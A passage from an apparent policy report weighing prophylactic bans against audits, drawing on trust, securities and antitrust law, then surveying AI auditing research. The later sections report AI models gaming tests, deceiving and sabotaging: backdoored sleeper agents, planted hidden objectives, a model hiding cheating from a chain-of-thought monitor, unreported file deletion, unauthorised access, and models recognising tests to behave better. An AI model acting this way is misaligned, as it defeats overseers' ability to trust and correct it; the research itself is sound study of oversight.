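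By the early nineteenth century, judges had made this approach a strict rule, which lawyers call the "no further inquiry" rule. If a trustee buys trust property, the beneficiary can cancel the sale or claim the trustee's profit, and the court will not hear evidence that the price was fair. An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges strike down such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud".

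*Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein 2005) gives examples of how the ban on trustees dealing with their own trusts is too broad. Colbrook, an Illinois farmer, rented land from Gleeson, who died fifteen days before the planting season. Colbrook became trustee of the land and renewed his own lease for a year because good tenants were hard to find at short notice. In 1955 a court accepted that he had been honest and that the trust had lost nothing, but still gave the trust his profits from the crop. Langbein also imagines a trust that must sell a Monet at Sotheby's. The trustee's bid could win only if it were the highest, but the trustee cannot safely bid, so the trust may lose its best offer.

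### Whether better courts should soften the rule

Langbein traces the ban to the English Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts and was very bad at establishing facts. Witnesses answered written questions that lawyers had to draft in advance and could put only once, and nobody cross-examined them at a trial. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor, who had many other duties, was the only judge. Lord Chancellor Eldon said in 1803 that no court could get at the truth in most cases of this sort. Langbein calls the result "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about an endless Chancery suit.

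Courts can now order trustees to produce documents and can watch lawyers cross-examine them. Professional trustees keep detailed records, and the law increasingly requires trustees to tell beneficiaries about important transactions without being asked. These changes have raised d in the cost comparison, which weakens the case for a ban. Langbein would still presume that a self-dealing trustee had done wrong, but would let the trustee prove that the deal was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. American company law made a similar change long ago. It once applied the trust rule to directors, but now generally allows a director to do business with the company if the director discloses the conflict and colleagues with no stake in the deal approve it as fair.

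The law professor Melanie Leslie defended the rule in a reply later the same year. Leslie argued that many beneficiaries cannot monitor a trustee and can rarely sell their interest and leave, as a shareholder can. If trustees could defend self-dealing as fair, a beneficiary might have to pay for a trial about the value of a family business on which the trustee holds nearly all the information, and some beneficiaries would give up. On this view, a flat ban does less harm than Langbein's cases suggest, because a trustee who wants to propose a good deal can ask for permission first.

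Langbein concedes that a trust usually has no panel of independent colleagues to approve a deal, and that amateur trustees keep worse records than banks. He would require trustees to pay the beneficiary's legal costs if they could have sought a court's approval but did not. But he thinks the old argument is illogical, because wrongdoing hidden by some trustees is no reason to refuse evidence from one who has hidden nothing. He seems to dismiss the argument too quickly, since the judge has to work out whether the trustee in court is hiding something, and a well-concealed fraud looks much like an honest sale. An auditor whose tests find nothing wrong with an AI model has the same difficulty.

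Leslie has since turned to the same conflicts at charities and universities. *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves* describes a contract under which Suffolk University paid $10,000 a month to the lobbying firm of one of its trustees, who also sat on the committee that set the president's pay. A review on the law site Jotwell reports that Leslie would prefer to prohibit all self-dealing by nonprofit boards. Leslie's second choice is a set of procedures that would usually make approving such a deal more trouble than it was worth, which in practice comes close to a ban.

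English courts have kept the strict approach for fiduciaries, meaning trustees, directors and others who owe someone undivided loyalty. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), advisers to a trust used information from that work to buy shares in a company after the trust had declined to buy them, and then reorganised the company. The trust also made money, from shares it held in the company. The House of Lords still made the advisers hand over their profit, after deducting generous pay for their work.

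In the UK Supreme Court case *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), the defendants had worked for a business that was recovering a dead billionaire's assets for the family. While still working there, they secured the work for themselves, and then they resigned. The trial judge let them keep 25% of the profits for their work and skill and ordered them to pay the rest, about $134 million. They argued on appeal that they could have made the same money lawfully, for example by resigning sooner. All seven judges dismissed the appeal. The majority said that accepting this defence would weaken the rule's main deterrent, the certainty that a disloyal fiduciary will have to account for the profit.

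That reason differs from Lord Eldon's, and it would remain even if courts improved. Eldon's reason also still applies. Wilde notes that English judges also refuse to speculate about what a client would have agreed to, because the answer often depends on facts that only the fiduciary knows. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, adds that the strict rule encourages fiduciaries to disclose a plan and obtain actual consent.

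### Asking permission first

A trustee can escape the ban in three main ways. The person who created the trust may have authorised the conflict. The beneficiaries may agree, provided they know the material facts and the terms are fair. Or a court may approve the deal beforehand.

Langbein considers court approval the most revealing of these exceptions, because the judge asks whether the deal serves the beneficiary's best interest, a question the ban stops a judge from asking after the sale. But the timing affects what the judge can learn. Before a sale, the trustee has to disclose the conflict, and someone acting for the beneficiary can get another valuation or look for a higher bidder. After a secret sale, the beneficiary has to discover that it took place. An exception that requires prior approval therefore keeps some of the benefit of harmless deals without relying on anyone to detect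 the harmful ones.

A regulator could similarly let developers apply to use a restricted way of training AI models. Informed consent would be harder to copy, because the people a dangerous model might harm are too numerous to ask. Approval also brings publicity, delay and expense, as Langbein points out, and Colbrook had only fifteen days. More seriously, a judge can value a farm about as well before a sale as afterwards, but a regulator reading a training plan may have little idea what disposition the model will acquire. Prior approval would then give the regulator a record of who was using the method, and perhaps a chance to impose conditions, but it wouldn't show that the method was safe.

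### Six months on the calendar

Section 16(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 takes profits from company insiders in much the same way, but it depends on the dates of their trades instead of a conflict of interest. It covers directors, officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a class of the company's shares. If one of them buys and sells the shares less than six months apart, in either order, the company can claim the profit. Congress wanted to stop insiders from trading on news the public had not heard, but the company does not have to show that the insider had such news. Thomas Corcoran, who helped draft the Act, told senators that nobody could prove an insider's intentions and that the law needed a "crude rule of thumb".

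Suppose a director and a finance chief each buy 10,000 shares in their company at $20 on 1 February. The director has no inside information and sells in June to pay for a house. The finance chief has seen promising results from an unannounced drug trial and waits to sell until August, well after the company publishes them.

| Insider | Sale | Used inside information? | Profit | Owed under section 16(b) |
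| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director | 1 June, at $26 | No | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Finance chief | 15 August, at $30 | Yes | $100,000 | Nothing |

The rule gets both of them wrong. It would also miss an insider who sold long-held shares the day before bad news, if that insider bought none in the six months before or after the sale. The finance chief may still be liable under the general law against insider trading, but only if someone proves what the finance chief knew. American securities law therefore combines a ban with something like an audit. The ban discourages insiders from seeking a quick profit on inside news, because they would have to wait six months and risk a fall in the price. The general law can still reach more patient offenders.

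Courts even take "profits" from insiders who have lost money. They match the lowest purchase price with the highest sale price and ignore the pairs that produce a loss. Suppose an insider buys 1,000 shares at $30, sells them at $20, buys 1,000 at $15 and sells those at $18, all within six months. The insider has lost $7,000 overall. A court would match the $15 purchase with the $20 sale and order the insider to pay $5,000.

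The rule is harsh, but an insider can avoid it by waiting, so its over-breadth does fairly little harm. Breaches are also easy to find, because the Act requires insiders to report their trades publicly, now generally within two business days, and lawyers search the reports for matching pairs of trades. Easy detection matters because an insider who is caught gives up the profit but pays no fine, so a fair chance of escaping notice would make the trade worth trying. Langbein quotes the same point as a criticism of the trust rule, which has no public register of trustees' dealings to expose breaches.

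When a test is simple, people can also see how to stay just outside it. In 1967 Emerson Electric bought 13.2% of Dodge Manufacturing's shares. It sold them all within six months, first reducing its holding to 9.96% and then selling the rest about two weeks later. The US Supreme Court held in *Reliance Electric v. Emerson Electric* (1972) that the second sale fell outside section 16(b), because Emerson by then owned less than 10%. If regulators banned a training method only for models above a certain size, some developers would no doubt build models just below that size.

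### Agreements that courts condemn without inquiry

In antitrust law, judges explicitly choose between banning a practice outright and examining its effects case by case, and they have sometimes changed their minds. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the "rule of reason", under which a judge examines the market and the agreement's effect on competition. Some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal "per se", which means that once the plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the defendants cannot argue that it did any good.

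In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), about 70% of the doctors in Maricopa County belonged to a foundation that set maximum fees for treating patients with certain insurance plans. The doctors argued, plausibly, that the limits kept premiums down. The Supreme Court condemned the arrangement by four votes to three without deciding whether they were right.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that a full inquiry into a market is long and expensive, and that judges are not especially good at it. Once experience lets a court predict with confidence that a type of agreement would fail the rule of reason, the court can presume that all agreements of that type are unreasonable. Stevens accepted that this would invalidate some reasonable agreements, but he thought the gains in certainty and efficient litigation were worth it. He added that insurers could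 set maximum fees themselves, so patients could benefit from capped fees without an agreement between doctors. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought the Court had condemned a novel plan on a thin record when the plan might well have been saving patients money.

*Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007) concerned an agreement between a manufacturer and its retailers. Leegin sold Brighton belts and handbags and refused to supply shops that discounted them. When it cut off a Texas shop that had marked Brighton goods down by 20%, the shop sued and won almost $4 million. Such minimum resale prices had been illegal per se since a 1911 decision, *Dr. Miles*. The Supreme Court overruled that decision by five votes to four.

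Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied heavily on economists. A minimum price can help customers if it leads shops to spend money on trained staff and displays, which they may not do if customers can get their advice and then buy from a discounter. It can also help a cartel keep prices up. Because minimum prices could help or harm customers, Kennedy concluded that courts should examine each case under the rule of reason. Justice Stephen Breyer answered in dissent that economists had known about both effects for decades and that nobody had shown how often the good one occurred. He cited a Justice Department estimate that prices had been 19% to 27% higher where states had allowed the practice.

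### How much experience a ban needs

On Stevens's account, courts condemn a practice by category only after long experience of it, which suggests that regulators who have watched large AI models for a few years should wait before imposing bans. The case itself slightly weakens this argument for waiting. The lower court had hesitated partly because judges had little antitrust experience with medicine. Stevens replied that they had plenty of experience with price-fixing and did not need to start again for each industry. An AI regulator could likewise rely on experience with an older practice, but only if the new practice is an instance of it.

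Courts have not always followed Stevens's principle. In *White Motor* (1963), the Supreme Court declined to ban manufacturers from giving dealers exclusive territories because it knew too little about the effects. Four years later, in *Schwinn*, it largely banned such territories though it had learned little more about them, and in 1977 it reversed itself. The *Dr. Miles* ban of 1911 also departed from the principle, because it rested mostly on an old common-law objection to sellers controlling goods after selling them and hardly at all on evidence about prices.

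Lord King had no such evidence in 1726 either, so he reasoned from what a trustee would be tempted to do. More experience might not have helped much, because Chancery could have watched trustees buy trust property for a hundred years without learning how many had cheated. Regulators can learn how common a harm is by waiting only if they can recognise it when it happens. They may not recognise harm from a hidden disposition unless researchers devise better tests in the meantime.

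How much experience is needed also depends on what people lose under a ban. A per se rule stops businesses from making agreements that may have no substitute, so judges want q, the harmful share, to be close to one before they adopt it. Section 16(b) probably catches many more innocent trades than guilty ones, but Congress could accept that because honest insiders lose little by waiting. A regulator who doesn't know q therefore has a stronger case for a ban where, as with Miranda, people have a close substitute.

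### Taking a ban away

The ban on minimum resale prices lasted 96 years, partly because a per se rule keeps out the evidence against it. In *Leegin*, the trial judge refused to hear the company's expert on how its pricing policy helped competition, because *Dr. Miles* made the testimony irrelevant. The justices had to rely on economic theory and on what had happened between 1937 and 1975, when federal law let states permit the practice. An AI ban could be as hard to correct if it had no exception for research.

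Other bans have shrunk gradually. Legislatures have exempted whole classes of conflicted transactions from the trust rule. For example, a bank acting as trustee may deposit the trust's money with itself. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, as JD Supra quotes it, an agent who acts carefully in the client's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits. Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission exempt transactions that fall outside the purpose of section 16(b), and the Commission has done so for many of the shares that companies grant to their own executives. An agency can make exceptions much faster than a court can overrule a precedent, but the companies it regulates will lobby it for them.

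Removing a ban does not guarantee that a good inquiry will replace it. The law professor Michael Carrier found that in 215 of the 222 rule-of-reason cases American courts decided between 1999 and 2009, the plaintiff failed at the first step, showing harm to competition. Some of those plaintiffs surely had bad cases, but for a shop like the one that sued Leegin, replacing a per se rule with a full inquiry may in practice mean having no rule. The same could happen in AI if a regulator lifted a ban on a training method before auditors could find the dispositions that method produces.

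## How well auditors find dispositions planted in AI models

Auditors of ordinary AI models cannot know how many hidden dispositions they miss, because nobody has a list of the ones that exist. Researchers therefore estimate d, the detection rate, by planting a disposition in a model and counting how often auditors find it. To estimate f, the false alarm rate, they also have to give auditors harmless models.

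*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an influential early experiment, tested whether safety training removes a planted disposition. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops Claude, trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The disposition survived and was most persistent in the largest models. In one version, adversarial training mainly taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests but just as badly when the real trigger appeared. Later that year, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple statistical test on such a model's internal activity could detect when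 it was about to misbehave. They did not know whether the test would work on a disposition that nobody had planted.

### The first blind audit

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind "auditing game", described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when users would dislike the result. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training, in place of human judges. For example, some of the training documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and the model began adding chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. It also exploited supposed flaws in reward models that were described in its training documents but that it had never been trained to exploit.

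Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth team was the only one that could not examine the model's weights or training data and had to rely on querying it. An outside inspector might well have the same limited access.

### AuditBench

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could start each run afresh. They planted 14 dispositions in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Some, like constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others are narrower, so that one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

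The researchers planted each disposition in four versions of the model, for 56 models in all. They trained two of the four on sample conversations that displayed the disposition and the other two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models revealed their disposition when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder method on half and a stronger one on the rest.

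The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), it had to submit ten guesses about the planted disposition. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Share of runs that succeeded |
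| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that shifts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper that writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that has the target continue plain text | 58.0% |

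In the last three rows, the helper is a second AI model that writes many different prompts and collects the results. When the investigator used the same three techniques without a helper, it did no better than with chat alone.

A good tool could improve detection of a particular disposition a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this disposition in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which sorts a model's internal activity into recognisable topics, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe that activity in words. Two of the helper tools raised this to 15. An auditor with only the chat results would have had 160 guesses to check across 16 lists, only one of which contained the right answer.

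That model belonged to the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on this group. On models trained on sample conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

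The investigator caused some of these failures. In two thirds of the runs where the plain-text technique was available without a helper, the investigator never tried it. The honesty tool often led target models to admit to misconduct they had not committed, and the investigator wasted time on the false confessions. In one case, the hidden disposition was cheating on programming problems and a tool's output pointed clearly to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators may make better use of the tools. Haiku 4.5 was not the best model available even in 2025, so its results probably understate what an auditor could achieve today.

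In the worked example near the start of the report, where an undetected harm counted as a loss of 1,000, an audit had to catch about 58% of harmful instances to do as well as a fully obeyed ban. The best AuditBench tool is almost exactly at that level on average and well below it on the hardest models. This comparison is generous to auditing, because the investigator knew that a disposition had been planted in each model and had ten chances to name it.

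### Adding harmless models

Every AuditBench model had a planted disposition, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in a smaller test of Anthropic's own procedure, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

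Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage by the other two, but the software lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts at once.

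The result is encouraging for overt sabotage, which is all the test covered. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and say sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. The test also included only two harmless models, which is too few to estimate a false alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flags 30% of harmless models would still clear both about half the time. However, the harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out than they would normally be.

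### When auditors do not know what to look for

Bowman was looking for sabotage, but auditors of a new model may not know what to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how much difference that knowledge makes. They defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including covert advertising, emotional manipulation and unsafe coding advice. They had two small models answer 4,000 prompts, with instructions that produced a hidden intention in half of the answers. Other AI models judged each answer, sometimes with a description of the kind of manipulation to look for and sometimes with only a general request to spot manipulation.

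With the description, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Without it, GPT-4.1 missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, missed 22% with the description and 52% without it. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% without the description but wrongly flagged 66% of the harmless answers. Also without the description, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10%, fewer than GPT-4.1, but missed 27%, which was more.

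Supplying all ten descriptions at once might seem an obvious remedy. GPT-4.1 then missed only 9%, but its false alarms rose to 29%.

These conditions were easy because each manipulation was blatant and contained in a single answer. The judges were also given the manipulative answers, whereas an auditor must first get the model to produce one. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that the EU's ban on manipulative AI will be difficult to enforce with current methods.

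### What happens when harmful cases are rare

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a dangerous disposition, and an audit catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the audit flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless models, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models are dangerous.

In the notation of the cost comparison, where q is the share of instances that are harmful, the share of flagged instances that really are harmful is

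dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

The table applies this formula to the imaginary audit and to the average error rates of two of the judges when they had no description.

| Share that is harmful | Imaginary audit (d = 90%, f = 5%) | GPT-4.1 (d = 80%, f = 19%) | o3 (d = 48%, f = 3%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 32% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 4% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the hypothetical audit's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. Auditors may stop taking flags seriously if nearly all of them prove false.

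Auditors could give every flagged model a second test with the same error rates. If the errors in the two tests were unrelated, about a quarter of the models that failed both would be dangerous. Passing the imaginary audit also lowers the chance that a model is dangerous, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

When harmful instances are rare, the case for a ban weakens even more than the case for an audit. Under the earlier assumptions, a harmless instance is worth 10 and running an audit means a loss of 1. If 1 instance in 1,000 is harmful, a fully obeyed ban loses 9.99 per instance. If each undetected harm means a loss of 1,000, the imaginary audit loses about 1.6 per instance, and having no rule loses only 1. The ban has the smallest loss only when the loss from a single harm exceeds about 85,000. Anyone who wants to ban a practice because auditors can't find the rare harmful instance should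 therefore be able to argue that it would be disastrous.

### A second kind of test

A follow-up test is most useful if it works differently from the first. In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues proposed one in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that does not require the auditor to find the prompt that triggers a disposition. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but updates only a small, randomly chosen part of the weights, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the disposition tends to pick up the behaviour faster than one that doesn't.

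The researchers tested the new method on five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, and the other never misbehaved. Ten established methods of eliciting hidden behaviour could not tell the paired models apart. When 5% of the weights could be changed, the new method distinguished the two models in every pair. It also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on, although the researchers had chosen models whose dispositions were already fairly clear.

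The auditors also tested dispositions that nobody had planted. A separate automated search had found that Qwen3.6-35B, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the auditors trained only 5% of the weights open to change, the model's score for false claims about running code was 64% of its score after unrestricted training. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero.

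Kane and colleagues did not estimate the method's detection or false alarm rate, or compare it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor must already know what to look for. It is therefore better suited to checking for a suspected behaviour than to searching a new model for unknown problems.

The Qwen result matters because planted dispositions may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a disposition changes a small and fairly recognisable part of the model, which may make the disposition easier to find than one that developed gradually during ordinary training. But researchers also train planted models to deny what they do, which may make their dispositions harder to find than accidental ones, since models with accidental dispositions have usually had no such training.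 The AuditBench rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often auditors would find dispositions in ordinary models, and nobody yet has enough natural cases to tell which.

### Misconduct that leaves a record

Auditors do much better when misconduct consists of actions they can look up afterwards. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. One test, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still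 using and did not report doing so.

Differences this large can help anyone choose a model, and a regulator could limit the rate without banning any training method. An outcome audit seems clearly better than a ban here, because the tests measure the harmful behavior itself and developers can work out how to reduce it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has measured cheating in tests of hacking skill. An AI monitor read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions, and the institute checked the monitor against cases that people had identified by hand. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models broke the rules and that, when asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Asking a model about its conduct is evidently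 less reliable than reading the record.

Even with a good record, auditors can miss incidents if they don't search all of it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that should have been included, and when staff came across that set in August, they found a fourth incident, from January.

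### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a good guide to a model's behavior elsewhere only if the model doesn't act differently when tested. One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's blind audit was ordered to release another AI model without permission. It refused, after writing in its reasoning that refusing might build trust if this was a test. Without that reasoning, which revealed its motive, the refusal would have looked exemplary.

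*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only when something about the input suggests a test. The clue can be as slight as an unusually tidy prompt. The argument covers both models that adapt strategically and models that have learned habits specific to tests, since both produce the same answers. The paper does not show how common either kind of model is.

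Models have disrupted real audits by remarking that they were being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator later declined to assess another model's alignment for the same reason. Ivanov identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the model as Claude Opus 4.6 (*Igor Ivanov's Shortform*).

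Those models mentioned their suspicions, but a model can also recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the British institute's comparison of Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When testers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of them, down from 11.0%. An auditor who counted only unprompted mentions would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

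Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether current tools for examining internals could detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it took a prompt to be a test, and to leave its suspicion out of its reasoning. They then applied three families of tools to the model's internal activity before the sign appeared, but none reliably predicted it.

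The researchers regard this as an easy setting because the model relied on conspicuous clues. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard set of exam questions but only 0.2% of answers in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to harm its employer. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether tools can detect that a model has recognised an exam question, which is quite different from detecting that it has recognised that such a scenario is staged.

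Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests. The model became more willing to help with harmful requests, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. How much auditors should discount a clean test result therefore depends on the disposition they are testing for, and they will often not know the right amount.

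### Traits that pass through clean data

Auditors who examine a model's training data instead of the finished model, and remove whatever might teach a bad disposition, can still fail to prevent one, as Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version that *Nature* published the following year. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

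Harmful dispositions passed to students in the same way. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers began to produce harmful answers, although the researchers had removed every number with an unpleasant association. They call this subliminal learning. It occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. A theorem in the original paper suggests why, though the details remain unclear. If two models start from the same weights, slightly adjusting one to imitate the other on any material also tends to make it more like the other in general.

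Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computing power by training a small add-on to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. It also depended on context. One student model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when testers used the same background instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% without them.

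Later work has found the effect in more settings but has not fully answered this objection. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks it tested, but also used LoRA. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it in ordinary prose. When a student was trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's faithful paraphrases, its preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points if the texts were unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 if they contradicted it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which a trait passed through prose between models of different designs. Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original GPT-4.1 results also depend on a method like LoRA.

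Researchers disagree about whether better inspection could solve the problem. One candidate is data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. The full title of *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) includes the answer "Not Reliably". However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer of traits without making the student model worse at its task.

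A developer could instead control where training data comes from, refusing to train on anything written by a suspect model, however innocent it looks. This prophylactic rule has some of the advantages of the rule in *Keech v Sandford*, where the court needed to know only whose name was on the lease. An inspector could check a company's records of which model wrote which data without having to detect anything in the data itself. The rule may also be only modestly overbroad, because a developer can often have a different model write the same kind of data.

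But the rule works only for data with a known origin, and text from the public web contains a lot of unlabelled AI writing. Someone must also decide which models are suspect. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* suggests testing the model that generates the data, but this is still an outcome audit, done earlier and with the same chance of missing something. A ban on all training on AI-written data would avoid this problem, but developers would lose a useful source of data. Anthropic, for example, uses its existing Claude models to write training data for their successors.

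## The laboratories' rule against grading a model's reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic already follow a prophylactic rule about training, although no law requires it. During reinforcement learning, a grader (a simple program or an AI model) scores each of the model's attempts. The rule allows the grader to score what the model did but not its chain of thought. If a coding model writes "I'll fake the test result" and then fakes it, the grader may withhold the reward for the fake result but has to ignore that sentence.

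Laboratories refuse to grade a model's reasoning, even though an admission of cheating there is the clearest evidence of misconduct that anyone is likely to get. They refuse because training changes whatever the grader scores. A model that loses reward for cheating it has admitted can regain the reward by cheating less or by admitting less, and the developer sees the same improvement either way. The rule differs from a drinking age, which legislators set because inspecting each sale for harm would not work. Reading a model's reasoning works fairly well, and the rule is meant to keep it working.

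### The experiment behind the rule

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model, of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, on programming tasks. Each task gave the model a partly written program and a set of automated tests to pass. An older model, GPT-4o, acted as a monitor and flagged attempts to subvert the tests.

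The monitor was far better at detecting cheating when it had access to the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". During training, the model learned two tricks that worked in nearly every task. OpenAI's staff noticed both and fixed the bugs that allowed them, and the cheating rate fell sharply.

The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor, here reading only the chain of thought, flagged an intent to cheat. The penalised model cheated less often than one trained without the penalty and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one example, the unpenalised model wrote that it would skip all the tests and did so. The penalised model wrote at length about why a counter might be going up at the wrong moment,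 then replaced a test's check with a line that does nothing.

A developer could easily mistake this for success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model cheats in 10% of attempts and a monitor catches 90% of the cheating. The monitor then flags 9% of attempts and misses cheating in 1%. If a penalty cuts cheating to 6% of attempts but also cuts the share the monitor catches to 5%, flags fall to 0.3% of attempts and missed cheating rises to 5.7%.

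OpenAI acknowledges that the experiment made hiding unusually easy, because a monitor that could also see the edited test would have had a good chance of catching the trick. The result therefore shows only that a chain of thought can stop being informative under pressure, not that a penalised model can cheat without anyone detecting it.

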